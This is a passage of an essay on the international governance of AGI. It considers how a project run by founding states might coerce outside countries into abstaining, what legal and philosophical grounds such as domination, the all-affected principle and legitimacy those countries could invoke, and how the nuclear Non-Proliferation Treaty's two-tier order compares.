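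Nicaragua did better with its 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and required a year's notice to end. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo. Twelve judges found that the embargo broke the treaty. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a country's essential security interests, but the judges saw no evidence that Nicaraguan policies, which had been much the same for four years, had suddenly become a threat to American security.

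A country facing the project's ultimatum should therefore check its trade treaties with the founders, though they may protect it less than Nicaragua's treaty did. If a treaty can be ended with a year's notice, it protects trade for only that year. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the Court did not apply, has a looser exception for whatever a state "considers necessary" to its security, and the founders could make a stronger security case about frontier AI than the United States made about Nicaragua. It may also be hard to find a court with jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued, so a country that wanted to sue it there now would usually need a treaty that sends disputes to that court.

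If the country gave in and signed, it would have little hope of escaping the treaty by claiming duress. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. The rule does not mention economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries tried to add economic pressure but settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

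An outside state's right to refuse to abstain is therefore as strong as any right it has in international law. But unless a trade treaty prevents it, the project may make refusing very expensive, and a poor country that cannot afford to refuse could find little practical difference between this and an order to abstain.

### Harm across borders

Outside states have a more promising claim if the project endangers them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships, because it must have known the mines were in its waters and gave no warning. The Court applied the principle that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to injure foreign countries.

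Environmental law has developed this into a duty to prevent serious harm before it happens. On 23 July 2025 the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change that affirmed an "obligation to prevent significant damage to the environment" and a duty to co-operate in good faith, as UNRIC's *Climate* reported. The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice historic advisory opinion on the obligations of states*. This means a government must take the precautions it reasonably can, including making scientific information available, but isn't automatically to blame if harm still occurs.

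Several features of the opinion would help an outside state. Gilbert + Tobin's law firm note, *A landmark climate verdict*, explains that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so in principle a country could complain about reckless conduct before suffering any injury. Another firm's note, Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, explains that climate treaties do not displace the customary duty. By analogy, the founders of an AGI project couldn't use their own treaty as an excuse. The judges' inquiry also covered the conduct of "non-State actors" under a state's jurisdiction or control, according to the opinion's text in a United Nations document. If the same approach applied to AI, the United States would have to supervise the company that built the model.

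But the opinion is about greenhouse gases and the environment, so it would apply fairly directly to a large data centre's emissions. A model that broke into hospital computers in São Paulo would have more in common with the Albanian mines, and a court would have to decide whether a rule about known dangers covers software that behaves in ways its developers did not expect. The judges said in 2025 that they could not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down", and they left causation and the division of blame to individual cases. An injured country would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show what that model's supervisors should have done differently.

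No general rule obliges an inventor's country to compensate foreign workers for economic harm from competition, such as the lost income that Abungu and colleagues fear. The law is more helpful in their worst case, mass death, but compensation would then be of limited use.

The duty is therefore most valuable before an accident. An outside state could demand that the project test its models, warn other countries of serious risks and share what it knows about them. The founders would object that test results might help thieves and rivals, and a court might let them withhold some details. Kenya could still make this claim without a chip industry or a share of the votes, but the claim would not entitle it to stop a release or receive the model.

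If Kenya turned down abstention and trained its own frontier model, it would owe the same care to its neighbours and to the United States. It couldn't defend the project as a purely domestic matter, because the International Court of Justice recognised a state's freedom over its domestic policy only if the policy "does not violate any obligation of international law". A latecomer might find the standard hard to meet, with fewer safety researchers than the centralized project and a strong reason to hurry. If it neglected safety to catch up, the founders could fairly call its effort unlawful.

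The founders could not derive a general ban from the duty of due diligence. The duty requires care, and a country that ran the same tests as the project and secured its models equally well would be taking the same care. If no precautions were good enough, the duty would forbid the project too. To justify a monopoly on this ground, the founders would have to prove that they could build AGI safely and that nobody else could. Other governments would then have good reason to ask for evidence of both claims.

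## Is exclusion wrong even if outside states gain from it?

Suppose the founders could prove both that they could build AGI safely and that nobody else could. Their project succeeds and provides its models cheaply to Ghana, which has promised not to build a rival. Within twenty years Ghanaians are healthier, several times richer and safer from war than they would have been without the project. Although the project has never threatened Ghana, it has never given the country a vote. It isn't obvious that anyone in Ghana still has a valid complaint.

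Everything has gone well in the example, so excluded countries cannot complain about lost jobs, accidents or unpaid shares. They can still object to their political standing, because some countries make the decisions and the others live with them. Philosophers have debated this issue for decades in relation to colonies, electorates and polluting factories, and several of their arguments also apply to AGI. Some support only a guarantee against mistreatment, while others support giving excluded countries a vote.

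### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people are free in a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere with it at will. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Pettit calls being subject to such a power "domination", and *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) extends the idea from persons to countries. On its account, citizens are free only if they control their own state. If an outside power can change what that state does, the citizens control it only in part, so whoever dominates the state also dominates them. A colonial government that treated people well would still dominate them, because nothing would oblige it to go on doing so.

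Pettit counts penalizing an option as interference, as well as removing it. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan penalizes an option when it lets a country train a large model but then cuts off its AI-related trade. Pettit suggests judging relations between countries by whether their representatives can talk straight to one another, without having to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Ghana's ambassador in Washington might be unable to talk that way even if no American official had ever raised the subject of AI.

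The founders could answer with Pettit's own theory. He grants each people only those "sovereign liberties" that all peoples can enjoy together, and these don't include a liberty to contribute one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. If a hurried AGI programme in Ghana would endanger everyone, Ghana never had a right to run one, so a ban takes away no right it had. But, as with the legal duty to prevent harm, the same reasoning applies to the United States, and the founders would need some authority from other countries to build AGI on their behalf.

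They might say that Ghana gave this authority when it promised to abstain. Pettit allows that a constraint isn't domination if a state has endorsed it, for example by treaty. However, he counts it as interference when an international agency threatens to withhold important assistance unless a state complies, so a promise that a state makes in order to keep its trade is doubtful evidence that it endorsed the constraint.

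Two hypothetical projects supply Ghana with the same models at the same price for thirty years, and neither ever interferes. The first project's board can cut Ghana off by a simple vote. The second project can do so only for reasons listed in advance, after a hearing before judges whom the founders don't appoint, and Ghana holds copies of the models that nobody abroad can switch off. Ghana's income would be the same under both projects, but under the first, its finance minister has to consider how the board might react before she taxes a founder's company or buys Chinese chips.

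Someone who cares only about results can explain this too, by saying that the unconstrained project is riskier. To separate the two views, suppose that its board is perfectly reliable and everyone knows it. Pettit would still object, but his objection is now much less persuasive, because it is hard to say what Ghanaians lose if their minister has nothing to fear. No real government can offer that certainty, though. American presidents serve four-year terms, and foreign users of American models did lose their access in June 2026. In practice, therefore, both views recommend limits that outside states can enforce. (Whether such limits would hold is a separate problem.)

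The founders must also be unable to change the limits. Under Forethought's draft treaty, amendments need two-thirds of the vote, which the founders hold between them, so they could repeal any promise they had made to Ghana. But even in the well-constrained project, Ghana has no vote. Pettit's argument gives outside states a strong claim to fair procedures and secure access, but it needs further premises to give them a say in what the project builds.

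### A vote for everyone affected

Robert Goodin supplied such a premise in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it. But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for most questions means nearly everyone alive. This sounds much less absurd for a decision about AGI than for one about local parking.

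In his later paper *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) proposes a way to put this idea into practice. He argues that neighbours vote together only because they used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another. People now have such dealings across continents, so he would leave local matters to local governments and add a higher tier, with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders has a vote.

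Goodin would give each person one vote there, provided the tier handled enough different subjects for people's large and small stakes to balance out. That wouldn't work for a single-task body such as a water board, which might have to weight votes by how much each person stood to gain or lose. An AGI organisation has a single task, although AGI might affect so many parts of life that the stakes would balance anyway. If they didn't, somebody would have to measure them, and people would have good reason to exaggerate their own. Votes by investment, as in the Intelsat plan, reflect what a country can afford to invest, not what it stands to lose.

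*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one but points out some awkward consequences. Rights based on interests needn't be equal, and the principle can exclude people as well as include them. If the project had to decide how its tutoring software should handle Twi, which millions of Ghanaians speak, Americans would have little claim to vote at all, let alone to 52%.

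In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Anna Stilz rejects the principle. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. The woman's answer will affect all of them deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. The same is true of organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, and they had no right to vote on its admissions policy, although justice forbids Harvard to discriminate by race or sex. Stilz concludes that we first have to know who has the right to make a decision, and that we can't find this out by counting the people it affects.

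An American government could use the same argument to defend a project of its own. It could say that the chips, money and scientists are American, and that other countries may object if the project harms them but have no right to help run it. That is a reasonable defence of a project that merely keeps its models to itself. But Harvard doesn't forbid the people it rejects to found another university, so the argument doesn't defend a project that requires other countries not to build AGI themselves.

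This difference matters a great deal under the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to those whom the rules bind. On this view, a US-only project would owe Ghana nothing, while the Intelsat plan would owe it a vote on the compute limit, which restricts what Ghana may do. The founders could reply that the limit binds only countries that accept it, but this is less convincing when countries that refuse lose their AI-related trade. If the United States went further and made it a crime for anyone in the world to train an unlicensed model, Ghanaian engineers would plainly be subject to American law. Goodin notes that states already claim such powers over foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism.

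Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of the narrow principle and suggest treating it as part of the broad one. Outside states would probably still do better to rely on the narrow principle. They would then be claiming a say over the limit and its enforcement, which is much easier to grant than a say over everything the project does.

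A vote might not be worth much to a country that others can easily outvote. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. In a joint vote, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. A commission that gave Bolivia no vote but heard its appeals might treat it more fairly. Ghana has about 0.4% of the world's people and could lose every vote in a global electorate, so it too might gain more from a right of appeal. Stilz acknowledges that a right of appeal isn't democratic, since a benevolent monarch can also listen to petitions.

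### Equal terms and self-rule

Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) comes closer to the complaint that politicians in the Global South make. Colonial rulers killed, robbed and enslaved people, but Ypi asks what would have been wrong with colonialism if they hadn't. She answers that colonialism created a political association and denied some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Her argument doesn't depend on who owned the land, and it would apply even if the colonies had prospered.

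This applies to AGI only if there is an association between the project and the outside states. A project that sold its models abroad and asked for nothing else might not create one. A project that limited what other countries could build, checked that they complied and judged whether they were in good standing probably would. Its terms would be far from equal, because an outside state such as Ghana would be answerable to the founders but not the other way round.

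The comparison with colonialism has limits, because colonial governments controlled courts, taxes, land and labour, while the project would govern a single activity and would at least ask for consent. Critics can claim that the project shares one of colonialism's wrongs, but not that it is as bad. On Ypi's account, though, prosperity can't make up for unequal terms, so even a flourishing Ghana would have a complaint.

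Other philosophers start from the value of self-government. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own joint work. If the Allies had kept governing western Germany indefinitely, and had done it well, Germans would still have had reason to want their country back. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz make a more practical case in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They argue that people's well-being and self-respect depend partly on how the groups that shape their lives are faring, and that those groups usually know their own needs best, so they should usually govern themselves.

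Margalit and Raz defend self-government mainly for the good it does, so their case would be weaker if Ghana prospered even if it was excluded, but the concern about self-respect would remain. Few Danes feel diminished because Denmark doesn't build airliners, but they might if a treaty reserved airliners for other countries. Margalit and Raz's argument concerns peoples with a common culture rather than states as such, and many African states contain several such peoples.

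Self-rule is most at risk if AGI takes over much of the work of teachers, officials and judges. The values built into the model would then affect daily life in Ghana about as much as the law does, and the founders would have set the limits on those values. Ghana's parliament could still regulate the model or refuse to use it, but refusing would put Ghana at a disadvantage if every neighbouring country had accepted it.

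Ghana would want to protect what a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) calls technological self-determination. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define this as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies in line with its people's values, needs and strategic interests, without undue outside control. They note that the term can also apply to smaller groups, such as First Nations in Canada that claim ownership and control of data about themselves. They warn that benefit sharing could undermine this capacity if it came with conditions, such as a restriction on developing competing models, and abstention is a restriction of this kind.

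The effect would still differ from country to country. Ghana can't train a frontier model today, so by promising not to train one it would give up a future option but no present capacity. If the project also paid for data centres, engineers and a competent regulator, Ghana might be better able to adopt and regulate AI than it would be alone. India or Brazil would give up more, because they could more plausibly build a large model within a decade. All of them would face the dependence that Dennis and colleagues fear, because a country that has planned its economy around shared benefits is worse off if they stop than if it had never had them. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* makes a similar argument, that sharing can reinforce the concentration of power instead of changing it.

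Much depends on what "undue" means, which Dennis and colleagues leave open. Pettit would presumably call outside control undue if Ghana couldn't check it, and Ypi if Ghana hadn't had an equal say in setting it. A philosopher who judges institutions by their results would call it undue only if it made Ghanaians worse off.

### Results, and whose they are

In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. Parents may decide for a child because, and as long as, this is good for the child. Political power needs the same kind of justification, so people should have votes where votes lead to better results. If Ghana is richer and safer because nine other countries made the decisions, Arneson would say it has no complaint.

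The argument applies equally to the founders. America's 52% is also power over others, and on Arneson's view its wealth and chips don't entitle it to that power unless the results are better for everyone concerned. The Ghana example assumed that they were. In reality the founders would be judging their own performance, with poor information about life in Accra and little to lose if they got it wrong. That is a practical reason to give outsiders some influence. Arneson could accept it, but he would reject the idea that outsiders should have influence even when it made matters worse.

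A related reply is that states matter only because of what they do for people. That weakens the claims of the many excluded governments that aren't democratic. Pettit largely agrees. He thinks dominating a state is bad only when it means dominating a people that controls that state. In *The Domination of States*, Dorothea Gädeke (2016) challenges his view that only representative states can claim protection from outside domination. She thinks it overlooks that domination is a continuing relationship of power, and she would recognise every state as a member of the international order.

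Gädeke's position is safer for guarantees against interference. A dictator's subjects gain nothing if a foreign project can bully their government too, and they will need those guarantees if they ever replace him. Votes are different, since a dictator could use them to get surveillance tools. But this is no reason to exclude Ghana, India, Brazil or Jamaica, which all hold competitive elections. None of them is among the nine founders, who would have invited more democracies if they cared mainly about democracy.

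### Would the Intelsat plan be legitimate?

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard between these positions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought it unrealistic to require bodies such as the World Trade Organization to be democratic or fully just, but they required more than good results. Under their standard, a legitimate institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and live up to its own aims and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions and press for changes.

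The Intelsat plan has a good initial claim to consent because all nine founders are democracies. But it would restrict Ghana, India and Brazil, which might accept only to keep their trade. Buchanan and Keohane doubted that a weak state's consent means much when stronger states can make refusal too harmful. In the plan's favour, good standing depends on a country's conduct, so a country could end its abstention without breaking a permanent commitment, if it could bear the penalty.

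That penalty is the plan's main human rights problem. The kind of AGI Forethought envisages would presumably design most new medicines and seeds. A ban on AI-related trade could then cover most new goods, and patients would go without treatment because their government had refused a limit on computing. The draft includes a commitment not to use AI to persecute people, but has no exemption for medicine or food.

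The plan offers Ghana more benefits than a US-only project, which offers it none. It doesn't need to beat a UN project if MacAskill is right that one isn't feasible. The comparison with well-regulated private companies is much closer, and his main doubts about his plan are that it could be more bureaucratic than they are, make worse decisions and concentrate more power. He also doesn't consider a feasible alternative, which is the same plan with a right of appeal.

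Nobody can yet compare the project's conduct with its declared aim of developing AI "for the benefit of all humanity". But the founders decide by vote which countries are in good standing, and that rule is open to abuse. Ghana could comply with every term and still lose its status after an unrelated dispute with Washington.

The plan does worst on openness. It justifiably calls for very strong information security, but it includes no duty to publish reasons or test results. It has no outside inspectors or appeal court. Its only independent-sounding body is an expert committee that would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The treaty is temporary, which should give everyone a chance to reopen the terms, but the draft doesn't specify who would negotiate the permanent version.

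As drafted, the plan fails Buchanan and Keohane's standard, but it could pass with fairly small changes. Independent judges could rule on good standing, inspectors from outside states could work under secrecy rules, and medicine and food could be exempt from the trade ban. None of these changes would take any votes away from the United States, so MacAskill's doubts about what Washington would accept don't explain why outsiders should have no right of appeal. The changes wouldn't answer Ypi's objection, but the plan could still meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because they thought an institution could be legitimate without being just.

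### What if a company held the monopoly?

The basic complaint against an international project also applies to private companies, though few people hold American companies to the same standards, which may make the complaint seem unfair. Pettit counts multinational corporations among the bodies that can dominate a people. If one American company built AGI and nobody else could, Ghana would depend on its prices, terms of service and judgement of which customers to trust. Ghana might be worse off than under an international project, because it would be exposed to both the company and the American government, which can tell the company whom to supply. Under the Intelsat plan, the smaller founders would at least have some means of restraining the American government.

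A private monopoly would be better in one respect, because no treaty would forbid Ghana from competing. But without such a treaty, the all-subjected principle would give Ghana no vote on the company's decisions. Ypi's argument would also be harder to apply, since a seller and its customers don't obviously form a political association.

Foreigners could also own part of the company. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* explores an arrangement in which a private company develops AGI and investors around the world can buy shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could buy a sizeable stake, but Ghana could afford very little, and Ghanaian shareholders couldn't overrule an order from the American government.

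Ghana's position would therefore depend more on whether a monopoly existed than on who owned it. Competition among suppliers gives Ghana some protection today. It would lose that protection if one American company drove out all the others, even if no one had asked it to sign a treaty.

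## Why is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called a two-tier order?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is called a two-tier order because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to it. Critics have called it "nuclear apartheid" for decades, but most of the states it bars from having these weapons joined by choice, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

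### Atoms for Peace

The American offer behind the treaty goes back to *Atoms for Peace*, President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He admitted that the United States had lost its atomic monopoly several years earlier, and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

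An Indian diplomat, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, presided over the UN General Assembly when Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953. But he wanted the contributing governments to settle the details in private, and India, with no stockpile to contribute from, would have had little part in those talks. He didn't ask countries without the bomb to renounce it. The worldwide demand that they do so came a decade after the IAEA began work in 1957.

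### What each tier must do

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), separates the two tiers by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so by then, so no other state can ever qualify. India has had nuclear weapons for decades, but under the treaty it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state and could join only by giving them up.

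Under Article I, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or accept them. Neither article stops the five from building more, or from helping one another build them, as the United States has long helped Britain. India's delegate noticed in a 1967 draft that the five could still help one another and supposed that this might be an oversight, but the treaty still allows it.

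Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. It requires none in the five nuclear-weapon states, though they have opened some civilian plants voluntarily. It also forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear state unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. This restricts even countries that never signed the treaty, because most potential sellers did.

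In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members that can help others develop it must do so, with particular regard for poorer regions. The right holds only while a country keeps its promise not to build weapons. Because an enrichment plant can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, governments often disagree about whether a country is exercising the right or preparing to break the promise.

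In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The treaty bars non-nuclear states from developing the explosives, but Article V promises them the benefits at the lowest possible charge, with nothing added for research. India objected because it wanted to be able to carry out such explosions itself, not buy them as a service. The promise became worthless because the technology proved impractical.

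The main promise made in return is Article VI, which requires every party, nuclear or not, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. The early date applies only to ending the arms race, so disarmament has no deadline. The treaty sets no penalty if the talks fail or never start.

A member may leave under Article X if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Changing the treaty is harder than leaving it, because Article VIII lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states block an amendment, either in the vote or at ratification. The treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether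 to extend it for a fixed period or for good.

### India's objections

The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts of the treaty in August 1967 to a disarmament committee of 18 countries in Geneva. In September, India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, objected that the draft gave the nuclear-armed countries a "licence" to go on producing weapons and put its prohibitions only on the unarmed, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The General Assembly had asked in 1965 for a balance of obligations, and Trivedi said there was no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". The draft imposed a binding ban on the unarmed countries, but for the armed countries it offered only good intentions in the preamble.

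He also thought the treaty was based on a misunderstanding of why nuclear weapons spread. In the 1950s, British and French diplomats had argued that other countries would build the bomb unless the existing powers stopped making more. The existing powers kept making them, and France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. On this view, a treaty that let the big arsenals grow would not remove other countries' reason for wanting their own. When some delegates replied that it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to restrain themselves, Trivedi thought it just as unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome a treaty that restrained only them.

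Trivedi's objection to one-sided inspections is harder to answer. He said that if any countries deserved suspicion, it was those that had the weapons. India would accept inspections of any thoroughness if they applied to everyone, and the drafters could achieve this by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States". A defender could say that inspections exist to catch a country building its first bomb, so there is no point in inspecting countries that already have bombs. But Trivedi also wanted to stop new production in those countries, which would have given inspectors a reason to go there.

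Other countries shared India's objections. Romania, a Soviet ally, warned that without disarmament the treaty would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States". Sweden and Mexico had already proposed texts to fill the gaps on inspections and disarmament. The critics won the addition of Article VI, which was not in the draft. Trivedi had asked only for a "solemn resolve" to disarm, because he knew the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable.

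India wanted the same rule for every country, not compensation for abstaining from nuclear weapons. "Nobody wants any compensation," its delegate, Trivedi, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Cheap reactor fuel would still have left countries under different rules.

India's motives were more mixed than its speeches suggested. *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, cites government papers from April 1968 showing that India had decided to reject the treaty before the final debate and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Officials told India's delegate to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then explain that these didn't go far enough. One senior diplomat, M. A. Husain, thought it would be hard to defend putting disarmament in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised repeating the demand to justify not signing. He also called the distinction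 between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable", though India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion.

Weiss writes in *India and the NPT* that Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, was "undoubtedly interested in nuclear weapons from the start". The treaty is still unequal, but India's refusal to join is poor evidence of how an unarmed country with no nuclear ambitions would have judged it. Sweden, which had given up its own plans for a bomb, provides better evidence. It considered the treaty discriminatory and said so, but still joined.

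### Is the line arbitrary?

Indian officials have described the nuclear order as "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998). The term became better known after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests to American readers of *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five recognized nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence would not work in South Asia if it had worked in the West.

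Singh also argued that the real division was between countries protected by nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, and countries without that protection. The protected group included America's allies in Europe and Asia. He thought that only Africa and southern Asia were unprotected, which overlooks Indonesia, among others. The historian Shane Maddock makes a similar distinction, according to the Oxford Political Review's *Good Uranium, Bad Uranium* (2022). He finds three classes in the treaty: the five owners, their allies with access to the weapons, and a large group that has renounced them. Germany, as an American ally, is in a much better position than Ghana, although both have given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons.

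In 1999, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked why Western writers found some countries' bombs much more alarming than others'. According to Inkstick's *Oriental Is for Rugs Not for Foreign Policy*, he found a habit of thinking that "we" are responsible and "they" are unstable. This explains how people defend the treaty better than it explains how negotiators divided countries into two tiers. Article IX doesn't require a nuclear state to be responsible, and Mao's China met its cutoff date even though few people in Washington considered China responsible. Prejudice can have more influence when governments decide which new nuclear states to punish and which to forgive.

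The political scientist Shampa Biswas also accuses the treaty of nuclear apartheid, but she doesn't want more countries to have the bomb. She described herself as a nuclear abolitionist in an interview with Jadaliyya about her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014). According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the book argues that efforts to stop the spread of weapons distract from a hierarchy that serves powerful states and commercial interests. It also argues that some of the world's most vulnerable people suffer every day because of this hierarchy. In her view, admitting India to the upper tier would leave the hierarchy in place.

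Singh used the language of equality to justify joining the privileged, which is a serious problem for his argument. *India Doomsday Clock*, published in the magazine Himal soon after the tests, made this point. It mocked the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb, and argued that India had been safer before the tests than ten years earlier. Adding one more country to the privileged group does not end the inequality, just as South Africa's apartheid did not end when the government reclassified a few more people as white.

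The treaty's defenders can admit that the line is arbitrary. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and a treaty meant to prevent that had to stop counting somewhere. A date in the past was easy to check and gave nobody a reason to test a bomb in order to qualify. If every additional arsenal brings another chance of accident or war, five can be too many and nine still worse. Nine countries have the bomb today. (How much of the credit belongs to the treaty is disputed.)

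This argument supports limiting the number of nuclear states, but it doesn't explain why the same five should keep their weapons forever. It is strongest if those five are reducing their arsenals to zero.

Defenders also reply that the unarmed countries agreed to the terms. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call, printed by the IAEA, doesn't divide simply between North and South. Of the 39 African states that took part, 24 voted in favour, including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Indonesia and Mexico also voted in favour, while Tanzania, Zambia, Cuba and Albania voted against. Brazil, Algeria and India abstained, as did France, one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

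A vote in the Assembly doesn't bind a country to a treaty. Pakistan and Israel also voted in favour but have never joined. The later ratifications are better evidence of consent, though some governments ratified under pressure or for the sake of nuclear trade. But most of them also had a reason of their own. For many countries on the lower tier, the most valuable promises were the ones they made to each other. Kenya, for example, gained little from the promises of Britain or France but a good deal from knowing that no neighbour would build a bomb.

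### The promise to disarm

In August 1974, three months after India's first nuclear test, Swedish delegate Inga Thorsson told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the treaty was "discriminatory by nature" but that every country should still support it (*Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting*, 1974). The Soviet delegate had complained that such criticism weakened the treaty. Thorsson replied that the nuclear powers weakened it by not carrying out Article VI.

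Thorsson's example was a recent agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. She didn't think this would seriously limit the development of weapons. She read out a 1971 speech in which the same Soviet delegate had rejected such limits because they would encourage new designs for smaller warheads.

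Whether the five have broken Article VI depends partly on what it requires. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, all five are modernising their forces, and China is expanding its own. The five can claim that they have negotiated from time to time, and the article's wording doesn't obviously require more.

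In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice read the treaty's disarmament clause more strictly than its literal text, under which the five nuclear-weapon states could negotiate forever. The judges unanimously found a duty both to pursue disarmament talks and to "bring to a conclusion" those talks, a finding Singh noted with approval. But the opinion is not binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain for failing to disarm. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the Court dismissed the case on the president's casting vote without reaching the merits.

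In 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. Members could have renewed the treaty for a fixed period and reviewed the record on disarmament before each further renewal. Instead, on 11 May, they extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons received a statement of principles on disarmament and a stronger system of reviews. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, helped persuade other African governments to support the extension.

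Singh thought the treaty's indefinite extension made an unequal arrangement permanent, and he gave this as a reason for India's nuclear tests. The timing of the tests fits his argument, though India had been working on weapons long before the extension. He is right that the extension removed a deadline. His claim that the nuclear powers forced it on everyone else is less convincing, because they had only five votes and the decision needed a majority. Many governments probably accepted the loss of the deadline because they were more worried that their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons would lapse.

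Frustration with Article VI eventually led to a second treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. It has been in force since January 2021. The treaty has one tier, as Trivedi wanted, because it forbids every party to make, keep, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal. Most of the states that signed it still want nuclear power, and they could join because the treaty did not change their rights under Article IV.

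No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, nor has any member of NATO. The ban doesn't bind France, which hasn't joined it, just as the NPT doesn't bind India. Supporters of the ban hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, which could take a very long time if it works at all.

### One rule for friends

India's test in 1974 led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused most sales to any non-nuclear state that didn't open its whole programme to inspection. In September 2008, the group exempted India at the urging of the United States. The US Congress approved a nuclear trade agreement with India the same year. According to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT After 50 Years* (2018), people have argued ever since about whether India "had it easy". *India From Nuclear Apartheid to Nuclear Multi Alignment* (2016)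 quotes the remark that an embargo created because of India "would be lifted purely for India". By 2016, about two dozen countries had begun civil nuclear co-operation with India.

There were respectable arguments for exempting India. It agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection, which was more than it had accepted before, and promised to continue its halt to nuclear testing. It had not violated the NPT because it had never joined. But its military plants stayed closed to inspectors, and it kept its bombs, while Brazil and South Africa had opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors and received much the same trade. The suppliers could have set conditions open to any country outside the treaty, but they exempted only India, which the United States wanted as a partner against China.

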